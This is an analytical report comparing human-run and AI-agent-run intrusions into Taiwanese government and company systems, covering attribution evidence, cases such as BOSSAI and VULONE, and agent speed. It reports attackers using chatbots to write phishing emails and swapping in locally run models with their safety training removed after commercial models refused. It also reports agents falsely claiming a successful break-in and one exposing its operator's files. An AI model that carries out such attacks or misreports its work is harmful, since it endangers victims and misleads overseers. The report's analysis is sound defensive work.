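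RedJuliett ran a commercial website scanner on its own servers. Such a scanner automatically tests a site for a long list of known weaknesses and reports the ones that seem exploitable. Recorded Future also saw connections from Fuzhou to the scanner's login page, so someone there apparently logged in to run it.

The group kept using some of its infrastructure after Microsoft published details of it in August 2023. Recorded Future found the group still using digital certificates, the files that servers use to identify themselves, that Microsoft had published. Two of the server addresses on Microsoft's list were also among those Recorded Future found active in 2024. Blocking everything on the list would have stopped some of the later activity, so the group presumably expected that many organisations hadn't done so.

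### A research institute and a web host

The clearest account of theft from a government-affiliated body concerns a research institute. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, noticed suspicious commands there in August 2023 and traced the intrusion back to mid-July. It attributed the attack to APT41 with medium confidence, based on the tools, servers and methods used. It never found out how the hackers first got in.

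The intruders took over three computers, collected passwords and copied some documents. To stay hidden, they checked whether anyone else was logged in to a machine, presumably so they could stop if somebody was. They also deleted their original web shell and guest account after installing better ways back in.

Security software interrupted the intruders twice. It first quarantined parts of their main malware, ShadowPad, which Talos says has only been seen sold to Chinese hacking groups. The intruders then tried to run a backdoor from memory, and the software caught that too. Next they used a public project, written in Chinese, for hiding a well-known intrusion tool from antivirus programs. Talos thinks they may simply have followed the project's instructions.

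Dream's Amir Becker found it striking that the July agents researched new techniques when something blocked them. Human intruders had already done something very similar, and they also found the answer on a public code-sharing site. Talos doesn't say how long each change of method took, which is what we would most like to compare.

In 2025 Cisco Talos reported that a different Chinese-speaking group, UAT-7237, had broken into a Taiwanese web hosting company. A web host is valuable to spies, even though it isn't a government agency, because it runs systems for many other organisations. The group was particularly interested in the company's VPN and cloud systems.

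UAT-7237 also entered through known flaws in unpatched servers. It first quickly checked the machine to decide whether the target was worth more work. It then stole passwords, scanned the internal network and used the passwords to move to other computers. Most of its tools were open-source programs that it had altered to avoid detection, but it also had its own malware loader, SoundBill.

The hackers packed stolen login data into an archive ready to send out, but Talos doesn't report any theft of customers' files. The group created its VPN server in September 2022 and last used it in December 2024, so it may have used the same method for more than two years. We can't infer from these dates how long the group spent inside the web host, because it could have used the server against several victims in turn.

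UAT-7237 isn't on the NSB's list, but it may be linked to groups that are. According to SecurityWeek's *Web Hosting Firms in Taiwan Attacked by Chinese APT*, Talos considers it part of a larger group, UAT-5918, whose activity overlaps with Flax Typhoon's.

### What was already automatic

By 2025, software did much of the searching. RedJuliett's scanner could test many sites unattended, and the ShadowPad sample at the research institute automatically searched the network for other computers. Ready-made programs extracted passwords from machines the intruders controlled.

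Some attacks needed almost no human attention. According to 張, botnet infections made up 30% of the compromises that the National Institute of Cyber Security identified in government attack analyses and sent alerts about from January 2024 to April 2025. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The most common malware caught in the Institute's decoy systems was Mirai and its variants, which spread automatically between poorly protected devices such as cameras and routers. Much of this activity was probably unrelated to spying.

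Free tools also made it easier to start hacking. CrazyHunter, a ransomware group that attacked Taiwanese hospitals, got about 80% of its tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, 張 noted. The groups in the espionage cases relied on public tools too, but often customised them.

The weaknesses were also mostly ordinary. The main identifiable causes of government incidents in the same 16 months were badly designed websites (17%), software flaws (13%) and weak or cracked passwords (9%). In one of 張's cases, a maintenance company installed remote-access software on an agency's web server without limiting who could connect. Attackers guessed the password, moved to the server that managed the agency's accounts and used it to infect many other machines. In another, somebody stole the personal data in a database that an agency had left online after closing the website more than ten years earlier.

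### Where people were still needed

People mostly took over from automated tools when a result needed interpretation. A scanner can detect a known flaw in a server, but in the cases above a person decided whether the server was worth entering, which passwords to try elsewhere and whether to stop when an employee logged in.

Phishing could take a lot of human work. 張 counted 11 waves of targeted email against the government from January 2024 to April 2025, on subjects such as officials' declarations of assets, travel bookings and subsidy cases. In one type of attack, the hackers first sent a harmless message about registering for an event. When an official replied, they wrote back that they couldn't fill in the form and attached an infected file. Someone had to choose a believable pretext for each office and keep the conversation going.

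Building the tools probably took the most skill. BlackTech used four previously unseen malware families in the 2019–2020 campaign that Symantec studied, and the 2023 American and Japanese advisory lists twelve families of its custom malware. Defenders can make such tools less useful by publishing their details. Symantec's *Relentless Force* (2025) describes how another espionage group, Daggerfly, extensively updated its tools in 2024 and used them against organisations in Taiwan. Symantec thought the constant updating was likely a response to security companies exposing the group's earlier tools.

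Flax Typhoon avoided most of that work by using software its victims already trusted. It could continue after Microsoft exposed it because it had few special tools to replace. But operators who use ordinary software have to know what normal administration looks like and take the time to imitate it.

It is unclear whether a shortage of skilled people was the main limit on these campaigns. RedJuliett probed at least 75 organisations, but Recorded Future could confirm further activity inside only a small number. That could mean that RedJuliett had too few operators, that most of the 75 had good enough defences, or that Recorded Future missed some of the break-ins. Flax Typhoon barely used the access it had, which could reflect a shortage of operators or patience.

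None of the accounts gives the number of people who worked on an intrusion or the hours they spent. It is reasonable to guess that a shortage of people limited the intrusions, because a person can follow only so many networks at once, but nobody has measured this. The limit may also have been looser than it seems, since the ten agencies, four suppliers and dozens of Flax Typhoon targets show that human teams could already work against many Taiwanese organisations over the same period.

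### Chatbots as assistants in 2025

By 2025 some hackers were using chatbots for part of this work. 張 listed AI among six worldwide threats and cited IBM's finding that hackers used it to create websites, phishing emails and malicious code. But 張 did not report any use of AI in the briefing's attacks on Taiwanese agencies. The imitation ChatGPT address in the supplier case only disguised stolen data.

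The best evidence of AI helping hackers who were interested in Taiwan comes from three companies that studied overlapping activity. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* (2025) describes China-linked groups that sent phishing emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry between March and June 2025. One of them, which Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch, targeted investment analysts who followed the industry. The report focuses mainly on the targets and the malware, and its findings don't depend on whether the hackers used AI.

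OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that some of the accounts it had banned belonged to users whose activity overlapped with UNK_DropPitch. These users had asked ChatGPT to write phishing messages in Chinese, English and Japanese, help with their hacking tools and explain how to install open-source scanners, including FScan, the network scanner that Talos found at the Taiwanese web host.

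OpenAI concluded that its models had made existing methods more efficient without giving hackers new abilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it could see only what people typed into its own products. Still, the requests it described were modest. A competent hacker could already install a scanner, and the main gain was probably fluent writing in several languages.

Volexity, another security company, had investigated the emails from the victims' side. In *APT Meets GPT* (2025), it concluded with high confidence that the group, which it calls UTA0388, had used a language model, partly because the emails were so odd. Some mixed languages for no apparent reason, which a careful human writer would be unlikely to do. The AI had helped the group write more messages, but a strange email may also warn its recipient.

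These campaigns were aimed largely at companies, analysts and researchers, so they are weak evidence about attacks on Taiwanese ministries. A chatbot could draft the email, but a human operator still had to use any access it produced. The operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had already automated much more of the work.

### What the earlier cases measured

The table gives the figures that can be compared with the July intrusion. None of the table's sources gives the number of operators or the time between first access and theft. The table also omits undetected intrusions.

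| Case | Known extent | Time inside | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackTech, Taidoor and others, 2018–2020 | At least 10 agencies and 4 suppliers | Unknown | About 6,000 emails in one case; otherwise unknown |
| BlackTech at private companies, 2019–2020 | Several companies, three of them in Taiwan | A couple of days to a year | Unknown |
| Flax Typhoon, 2021–2023 | Dozens of organisations | Long-term, but no figure | No theft observed |
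| RedJuliett, 2023–2024 | 24 likely victims, about 60% in Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown |
| APT41, 2023 | 3 computers at one institute | At least a few weeks | Some documents |
| UAT-7237, reported in 2025 | One web host | Unknown; its VPN server was in use for 27 months | Login data prepared for removal |

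## Was the Chinese state behind the July intrusion?

The operator probably had ties to mainland China, but no public evidence shows that the Chinese state ordered the intrusion. Dream did not name a state or group. According to Focus Taiwan, Dream's researchers thought a connection to China was likely because of the language in the recovered files.

MODA said only that the source was overseas, which is a little surprising because other Taiwanese officials readily blame China for millions of attacks a day. Blanchard and Satter reported that MODA also said it had fully investigated the source, so it may know more than it published. But a public accusation against Beijing would more naturally come from the NSB or the Cabinet.

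### Simplified and Traditional characters

Dream found both Simplified and Traditional Chinese in the archive. Tenable says the operator's internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, and the stolen government data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use.

The Traditional characters in the stolen files don't help identify the attacker. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that they are "just Taiwan", because Taiwanese government files use them.

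The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, describes the files differently in *台网站疑遭中国骇客攻击 AI网攻为何越发难防* (2026). It says the attack system wrote its status reports in Simplified Chinese and used Traditional Chinese when analysing the target and testing its attack code. The agents may have matched the language of the pages they were reading.

If a person typed the Simplified Chinese text, it is good evidence of that person's working language, but it is less direct evidence if AI agents wrote it. AI models usually reply in the language of their instructions, so the operator probably wrote the instructions in Simplified Chinese, but may instead have copied a setup that someone else shared online. Anyone who wanted to mislead investigators could also have told the agents to report in Simplified Chinese.

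Language also can't establish where the operator was. CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* notes that there has been no formal attribution, then claims that Chinese text in the documents shows someone in China ran the agents. But people in Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified characters, as do many Chinese emigrants. Experts quoted in CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* were more careful, seeing a high probability that the instigator, "whether public or private", was linked to China.

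### A target list with many possible owners

The order of the targets also fits Chinese state involvement. Tenable matched that order to Chinese intelligence priorities, and Hogue-Spears thought the targets were consistent with mainland priorities.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because many other attackers would want the same things. Almost any foreign intelligence service would be interested in a government's login system and the country's energy companies. A criminal could sell the personnel records, while a spy could use them to decide which officials to recruit or send phishing emails to. The energy companies add little to the case for Chinese state involvement, since the evidence suggests that the agents only scanned them and may have chosen them without being told to.

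Spies also tend to want lasting access, as Flax Typhoon did. Dream wrote in its summary that the intruders installed backdoors, but Hogue-Spears pointed out that in Dream's detailed account, a login check blocked the web shell. Those statements could refer to different systems. But if the intruders failed to keep any access, the operation looks a little less like long-term espionage. The discrepancy is a good reason for a second company to examine the archive.

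### How the headlines went further

The Financial Times attributed the breach to "suspected Chinese hackers". Paganini (2026) quoted that wording under a firmer headline, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. TechRadar's summary went furthest, stating that "China launched" the attack, although the same article included Hogue-Spears's warning that the evidence doesn't establish that the state directed it.

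Those versions all relied on Dream's findings. Some commentators also took state involvement for granted. Matt Hartman of the Merlin Group, an American security company, told CPO Magazine that the capability "won't stay in state hands", which assumes that a state had it in July.

A Taipei Times editorial on 21 August still cited the Simplified Chinese text as the reason to suspect China. Nobody appears to have published a firmer attribution since.

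### Tenable's three hypotheses

Tenable compared three explanations: a state-sponsored operation, a contractor or "patriotic hacker" close to the state, and a false flag (an attack meant to make someone else look guilty). It ranked the contractor or patriotic hacker first, with state sponsorship "a close runner-up". It also warned that the attribution depends on Dream alone.

Tenable gives no probabilities and doesn't explain the order. One possible reason is its finding that, apart from the use of AI agents, nothing in the intrusion was more advanced than widely available tools. Another is that the intruders carelessly left the archive online. Neither reason is strong, because groups such as RedJuliett, which Recorded Future considers state-sponsored, also used public tools and left traces that investigators could follow.

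The language evidence can't help distinguish the state from a contractor or patriotic hacker either. Suppose an analyst starts by giving the state a 30% chance of being responsible, a contractor or patriotic hacker 50%, and everybody else 20%. Suppose also that either kind of mainland operator would leave notes in Simplified Chinese 95% of the time, and anyone else 25% of the time. Finding such notes should raise the state to about 35% and the contractor or patriotic hacker to about 59%, and lower everybody else to about 6%. The chance that the operator is linked to the mainland rises from 80% to about 94%, but the state is still three fifths as likely to be responsible as the contractor or patriotic hacker.

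The first two hypotheses also overlap. Tenable groups contractors with patriotic hackers acting alone, but a contractor who breaks into a ministry on an intelligence officer's orders is carrying out a state-sponsored operation. Tenable's ranking therefore doesn't mean that the Chinese state was probably uninvolved.

A false flag seems the least likely explanation. Russian military hackers did plant false clues to North Korea in the malware they used to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. But someone trying to frame China in July could have added much stronger clues, such as malware that only Chinese groups use. Leaving an archive online and hoping that a security company would find it would also have been an unreliable way to get Beijing blamed.

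Tenable's list doesn't clearly include an ordinary criminal who worked in Chinese and wanted data to sell. That possibility deserves more weight than the false flag because it requires no deception.

### Hackers for hire and the i-Soon leak

China's police and intelligence services buy some of their hacking from private companies. The best evidence about this market came in February 2024, when someone posted more than 570 files from a Shanghai company called i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, sales material, lists of stolen data and employees' chats, including complaints about low pay.

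In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked a target at a government customer's request. At other times it broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. It sold or tried to sell data to at least 43 police and state security bureaus, and charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

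Taiwan was among the targets. The leaked files listed 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-mapping data, which could help an army plan its movements or a company build a navigation app. The prosecutors also named Taiwan's foreign ministry as a victim. So a private Chinese company had a commercial reason to hack Taiwan's government and had done so before.

No public evidence connects i-Soon to the July intrusion, but its business shows why the question of whether the state was behind it may not have a yes-or-no answer. If a contractor stole the personnel records hoping to sell them to a security bureau, no official would have ordered the theft, but the state's willingness to buy such data would have motivated it.

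Hackers who work for a state may also steal for themselves. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes US sanctions against six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry. The US Treasury accused two of them of also stealing data from an Iranian telecommunications company and said some members of the group put their own profits first. So even if the July operation were traced to a state contractor, the contractor might have carried it out as a private job.

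### How investigators identified earlier groups

Investigators usually attribute an intrusion in two steps. They first group intrusions that share malware, servers or habits, then look for evidence that connects the group to particular people or an organisation. The first step can succeed without the second, so security companies often track a group for years without knowing who its members are.

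| Evidence | Earlier case | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive malware | Talos found ShadowPad, which it has seen sold only to Chinese groups, at a Taiwanese research institute | None reported |
| Reused servers | Recorded Future found RedJuliett using certificates and addresses that Microsoft had already published | Dream published no technical traces |
| Operator's location | Recorded Future saw logins from Fuzhou | Unknown |
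| Named people | US charges against alleged members of APT41 and employees of i-Soon | None |
| More than one investigator | Microsoft and Recorded Future studied what is very probably the same group | Only Dream has analysed the archive publicly |

Governments can often go further because they can seize servers and demand records from companies. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced they had seized platforms used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, according to a news list from the Hoover Institution (2026). CNBC reported the same day that court documents named NASA and the Justice Department among a Chinese group's victims.

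Governments don't always publish evidence for their accusations, though. The US Treasury said the Iranian hackers had robbed an Iranian company but offered no supporting evidence, and Uren asks how it could know. Taiwan's government might likewise name a culprit for the July intrusion without letting outsiders check its reasons.

### Fewer clues in the tools, more in the workspace

Public agent frameworks make the first step of attribution harder. BlackTech's custom malware was useful to investigators because few other people had it, but anyone can download OpenClaw or Hermes. Tenable compared the July operator with two others who used AI agents and found all three looked strikingly similar, although it knew of no organisational link or shared infrastructure between them. An investigator who grouped intrusions by tools alone might wrongly treat all three as one group.

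AI can also help established spies change their tools more often. Uren discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. Bitdefender ties the group to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite had seven families of remote-access malware in several programming languages, and it regularly changed its servers and encryption material. Bitdefender saw signs that AI had helped write the malware, including leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys. Uren expects AI-assisted malware development to make it much harder to group related attacks when attributing them.

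That seems right, but Bitdefender still linked all seven families to one group. Two of them shared an overall design despite being written in different languages, and Bitdefender suspects that the hackers gave an AI the same specification twice. It concedes that the similarity isn't conclusive. Investigators may be able to use shared designs as a new kind of clue, unless the hackers start routinely having AI redesign everything.

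An attacker's exposed workspace can help identify them more than distinctive tools would. Tenable reports that the operator in Unit 42's separate Hermes case accidentally left target lists, attack scripts, session logs and login details for online services where researchers could find them. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the operator worked from Zhuhai, a city in southern China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* also reports the operator's online aliases. An alias can lead to old accounts and forum posts, which can sometimes lead to a name.

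Cyber Security News (2026) describes another exposed workspace, with working folders for Taiwan-related intelligence requirements dated 8 to 12 June 2026. A list of requirements is better evidence of a customer than the language of the notes, although a contractor could have written it as a guess at what a customer might buy. No published evidence connects these folders to the July operator.

Dream's archive might hold similar clues, such as account keys, server addresses or an alias, but Dream hasn't published any. Dream may be protecting its methods or a police investigation, or the archive may contain nothing useful.

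### Beijing's response

The Chinese government doesn't appear to have answered the July allegation publicly. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters. CNN also asked the office, the foreign ministry and China's internet regulator for comment, and its report included no reply from any of them.

On 14 July, China issued its standard denial in response to reports of a China-linked intrusion into Paraguay's government systems. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposes hacking and combats it by law, and accused Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China.

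Beijing gives much the same answer when the accusation is specific. In 2025, security agencies from several countries warned about Chinese state-sponsored hackers and named three Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that Washington was enlisting other countries to vilify China, and brought up PRISM, an American surveillance programme. Beijing would probably deny the July allegation whether or not it was true, so neither a denial nor silence would be strong evidence either way.

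### Evidence that could name the operator

The most useful next step would be for Dream to give the archive to a second investigator, who would ideally also have the Taiwanese government's logs. Server addresses or attack code in the files might match those used by a known group. Finding no match would make a newcomer slightly more likely, but an experienced group could also have set up new servers for the operation.

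The company that supplied the AI model could know much more about the July operator, because a provider may hold payment details, login addresses and the instructions given to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the 2025 operation on Claude in six phases, from choosing targets to handing over the results. The Taipei Times reported that Anthropic's researchers linked that operation to the Chinese government. Dream couldn't identify the model used in July, and if the operator ran a downloaded model on private computers, no provider would have these records.

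Finding the operator still wouldn't prove that the state was involved. Investigators would need evidence like the i-Soon contracts, such as an order, a payment or messages with an official. The dates would also matter, because an order from June would show that the state commissioned the intrusion, while a payment in August might show only that an agency bought the stolen files.

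## Did the July intrusion remain a single case?

Between 30 July and 4 November 2026, security companies disclosed at least four more operations built around AI agents, three of which had targets in Taiwan. They weren't copies of the July intrusion. Only one clearly began after it, on 24 September, and evidence from the other three goes back to April or May, before the July operator started.

### BOSSAI and the ambulance calls

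*BOSSAI*, a 4 November report by the security company Acronis, describes a system of 12 AI agents that one operator aimed at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and Taiwan's emergency services. Nine of the agents were active during the 12 days Acronis observed, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

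The agents collected data or entered systems at about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). If the "hundreds" of targets numbered at least 200, the agents succeeded against at most about 5% of them.

In the most serious confirmed theft in Taiwan, the agents took emergency dispatch records covering seven Taipei districts, which listed the time, type and street-level location of fire and ambulance calls. They also logged in to the database of a company that supplies dispatch technology and took account data from a Taiwanese lender.

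The agents had no confirmed success in their other attempts on the emergency services. They guessed at logins for the national fire agency's single sign-on portal, and they only scanned fire departments in five cities. At the national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that didn't exist. It is unclear whether the agents stole medical records in Taipei. Acronis says in its summary that the breaches led to the theft of medical data, but The Hacker News noticed that in the detailed account of the Taipei patient platform, Acronis says only that the records were open to anyone.

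BOSSAI was less autonomous than its size suggests. Its agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the operator pasted one agent's output into the next by hand. Commercial AI models mostly refused to attack anything, so the operator switched to locally run models with their safety training removed, and these made many mistakes. The operator had also told the agents not to bother him, and Acronis reports that they skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task.

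Acronis was highly confident that the operator was one person in Hualien, a city on Taiwan's east coast, but found no specific aim beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. Twelve days later, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau gave a much stranger motive, which 張 (2026) reported for Newtalk in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*. Three men had allegedly used BOSSAI since April to break into fire service systems and sell news of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could then reach grieving families before their competitors did.

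The police investigation began with the September arrest of a man who allegedly told bereaved families that officials had sent him to arrange the funeral. Police wanted to know how he heard about deaths so quickly. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) reports that this led them to the three suspected hackers and a fourth man accused of selling radios set to fire service channels. A court ordered two of the suspected hackers detained. None of the men has been convicted, and Radar Digital notes that nothing published shows the three took part in every BOSSAI operation.

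The two investigations differ in some details. Acronis described one operator and the bureau described three. Both accounts could be true if one man ran the server and the others found buyers or did other work. The bureau also says the hackers got into the national fire agency, where Acronis saw only failed guesses. Acronis watched 12 days of an operation that the bureau traces back seven months, so the break-in may have happened before Acronis began watching.

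No published evidence connects BOSSAI to China. Someone who saw only the target list (ambulance dispatch, the fire agency and the disaster-response centre) could easily have taken the intrusion for preparation for a Chinese invasion, so the case is a warning about guessing the attacker from the targets.

### VULONE and the 66 projects

VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, published in October, describes a single operator running AI agents from one server. The Taiwanese targets included the Legislative Yuan (Taiwan's parliament), systems linked to the justice ministry, and China Airlines (Taiwan's main carrier). The operator also targeted Vietnam's defence ministry, Indonesia's intelligence agency and many companies, including bicycle sellers.

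VULONE, another security company, says in its introduction that the 66 operations took sixteen days, but the dates in its summary, 24 September to 14 October, span 21 days. Sixteen days is how long the server was open to the internet. Using 21 days lowers the rate from about four new operations a day to about three.

Of the 66 operations, 48 (73%) achieved some access. In 45 of those, the operator could run commands on the victim's machine, including six where the operator had full control of it. The 73% rate is not directly comparable with BOSSAI's 5% because the two have different denominators. Acronis counted every organisation that BOSSAI was aimed at, including those it only scanned, while VULONE counted "active projects" against named organisations. If the operator opened a project only after finding a promising weakness, most failures would not have been counted.

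The total of 48 systems also covers targets in every country, including the bicycle companies, so it doesn't show that anyone broke into the Legislative Yuan. Some headlines about "48 systems" in Asia could mislead readers on this point.

The number of agents is uncertain. VULONE found 116 worker containers, which are sealed-off software environments where agents do their tasks, but some may have run one after another, so 116 may overstate how many were running at once. The platform used an estimated 36.7 billion tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write, or about 560 million per operation.

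VULONE concluded that the operator spoke Chinese, was linked to China and was motivated by money. It found no evidence of state sponsorship. Comments in the operator's scripts were in Simplified Chinese, which is as limited a clue here as it was in July. The targets are better evidence of the motive, since payment firms and online shops are more useful to a thief than to most intelligence services. VULONE thinks the best chance of identifying the operator is through the billing records for their AI accounts.

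Spies can also obtain files that a criminal has stolen. While the server was open, it received requests from 19,307 internet addresses, and at least one other party was downloading the same databases as VULONE. Many of those visitors were automated programs that collect whatever they find. But the files included working login details for victims' systems, which anyone who copied the files could have used.

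### The September campaign with Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek

Hunt.io, which had co-written the report on Thailand's finance ministry, published another case on 3 September. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) links five open servers that Hunt.io recorded between 15 May and 4 August, based on a shared relay and reused accounts. The operator's framework, SecFlow, divided the work among specialist agents for reconnaissance, breaking in, collecting data and writing reports, and could switch them between Claude and two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Hunt.io lists five model set-ups but doesn't give the total number of agents.

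The best-documented Taiwanese target was the historical archive of the Kuomintang, now the main opposition party, so press summaries that describe this as a campaign against government systems are only partly right for Taiwan. The operator prepared an attack on the archive using a software flaw that has been public since 2014, but Hunt.io didn't list the archive among its confirmed compromises.

The three confirmed cases appear to be in mainland China. The operator got into an education company's AI platform, a university's campus-card system and, most deeply, the office network of the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator copied 822 staff account records and some health documents there, and created a new account to keep access. A hacker working for the Chinese state would have little reason to steal from a district office in the capital, but a criminal or a contractor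 who takes private jobs might. The username "Nie" appears on the operator's relays and in the file paths of the hacking tools, but Hunt.io didn't connect it to a named person.

SecFlow's agents also misled one another. One reported, without evidence, that it had found a way into a target. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning tasks that assumed the report was true. In July, the attack system caught at least seven such errors.

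Hunt.io says this was separate from a campaign it had reported in July, in which a Chinese-speaking operator used Claude Code and DeepSeek in four countries, including Taiwan.

### The lone operator in Zhuhai

The remaining case had the least to do with Taiwan. Unit 42 reported on 30 July that an operator in Zhuhai had tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with a Hermes agent running on DeepSeek. The report names no Taiwanese target, and the agent's own attacks targeted machines in mainland China.

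Unit 42 reconstructed one of the agent's sessions, from 7 May. After a single instruction, the agent found 84 servers running one product and abandoned them when its attack failed. It then compared ten families of software and chose another product, with 25,209 installations in China. It examined roughly 40 from a sample of about 100 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a page that was open without a login, and the agent couldn't find one.

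As far as Unit 42 could tell, the agent did not break into any systems. The same operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The manual and agent-run work together targeted more than 460 systems. CybersecAsia does not clearly separate the two when it says that the operator used DeepSeek through Hermes to target all of these systems and breached at least three organisations.

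Unit 42 nonetheless argues that "the margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been open to the attack. That reasoning could apply to nearly any failed break-in. An ordinary login requirement stopped the agent in the second half of the session.

### Was any of them the July operator?

None of the four reports identifies its operator as the one behind the July intrusion. Tenable says the Zhuhai operator has no known connection to that intrusion.

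| Operation | When it ran | Agent software | Operator's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion | 1–4 July | OpenClaw and Hermes | Unknown |
| BOSSAI | From April, according to the Investigation Bureau | 12 agents, linked by hand | Taiwan |
| VULONE's case | 24 September to 14 October | Cairn | Unknown |
| September campaign | Servers recorded from 15 May to 4 August | SecFlow | Unknown |
| Unit 42's case | Session logged on 7 May | Hermes | Zhuhai, China |

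The design of the two systems suggests that the July software and BOSSAI had different operators. The July software coordinated its own sub-agents, while BOSSAI's owner was still copying text between windows. MODA also said the July attackers were overseas, Focus Taiwan reported, but this is weaker evidence. The BOSSAI suspects allegedly worked through rented servers abroad, so MODA's statement wouldn't rule them out if it only described where the traffic came from.

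VULONE's operator is the more obvious candidate, but the connection is thin. The operator targeted systems linked to Taiwan's justice ministry, which was reportedly the source of the personnel records stolen in July. However, the ministry was only one entry in a list of 66 targets, and the operation started nearly twelve weeks later and used a different framework.

Without technical traces from Dream to compare with these cases, all we can say for now is that nobody has found a link.

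### A sample of careless operators

Researchers learned about all four operations from servers the operators had left open, as in the earlier Mexican and Thai cases. In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent caused the exposure. The operator asked Hermes over Telegram to share files, and it opened the whole home folder to the internet.

Hunt.io sells a product that searches for open servers. Professional intelligence units probably leave fewer servers open than freelancers and thieves do, so the lack of proven state involvement in these four cases is weak evidence about whether states are using agents.

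We can't estimate the total number of operations from this sample either, because nobody knows what share of operators leave a server open or what share of those cases researchers find and publish. If one operator in five leaves a server open and researchers find and publish half of those cases, four published cases imply about 40 operations. If half of all operators leave a server open and researchers find and publish every case, the total is only eight.

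The publishers also have something to sell, and most of their reports offer products or a demonstration. I'd put more trust in the findings that show agents' limitations, such as the errors Acronis catalogued and Unit 42's finding of no autonomous break-ins, because a company trying to frighten customers had no reason to invent them. VULONE's 73% deserves more caution until another investigator has examined the files.

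Criminals outside Asia also use similar systems. In September, Google reported that a financially motivated group had used several AI agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

### Is this now a regular part of the pressure on Taiwan?

Agent-run attacks have become a regular part of the hacking that Taiwan faces. BOSSAI was reportedly active from April, the July operator was active for four days, and VULONE's operator had Taiwan's parliament on a target list by October. Agents were probably trying to break into Taiwanese systems in every month between April and October.

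Successful intrusions into government are rarer. Thefts of Taiwanese government records are confirmed only for the July operation and BOSSAI, and police say BOSSAI belonged to local criminals. VULONE's operator may also have stolen such records.

"Pressure" usually means pressure from Beijing, and the evidence for that is much weaker. None of these operations has a proven link to the Chinese state, and two of the Chinese-speaking operators also attacked targets in mainland China.

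The best sign that established espionage groups are moving toward AI-run intrusions comes from two less dramatic cases. CybersecAsia reports that Huapi, generally considered another name for BlackTech, used an AI model believed to be DeepSeek in an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system. Another group, Slime22, used Claude Code against a Taiwanese technology firm, but only after breaking in. These cases show known groups using AI against Taiwanese companies, but not yet leaving agents to run an intrusion into Taiwan's government.

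## What do autonomous agents change compared with human operators?

How much autonomous agents change depends on how much time, money and skill human operators needed for the same work. Nobody has published those figures for the earlier intrusions into Taiwan's government, so most comparisons set a figure for the July intrusion against a guess about the earlier ones.

The best short comparison comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no products to sell. In November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said agent frameworks work faster than human attackers who lack them, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. It also said they are noisy and easy to detect, and that the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar.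 The NCSC handles real incidents, but Martin's account gives no measurements to support the agency's judgements.

### Speed

The July intrusion took a long time from start to finish. Cardiet compared it with four other cases and found that the two in which nobody directed the individual steps took the longest.

| Case | Who decided | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud break-in reported by the security company Sysdig | A person, with AI help | 8 minutes | From exposed login keys to running code |
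| Company network, reported by Unit 42 in September 2026 | A person set objectives, agents did the work | Under 10 hours | From a public interface to the victim's own AI systems |
| Chaos ransomware crew | People, without AI | Under 17 hours | From first access to launching the ransomware |
| July intrusion | Mostly agents | About 4 days | 12 attack waves, including scans of other organisations |
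| Hugging Face | Agents, during a test | 4.5 days | About 17,600 actions |

Cardiet concludes that duration depends on how tightly the attacker defined the objective. That may be true, but the five cases can't show it because each one measures something different. The July agents may have stolen their first personnel record within hours and spent the remaining days looking for more. Dream's archive might show when that theft happened, but no published account does.

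Agents can carry out individual steps very quickly. In an extortion case that Tenable cites, an agent worked out why one of its actions had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Unit 42 attributes the speed of its ten-hour intrusion to shorter gaps between steps, and its testers estimated that people would have needed two weeks.

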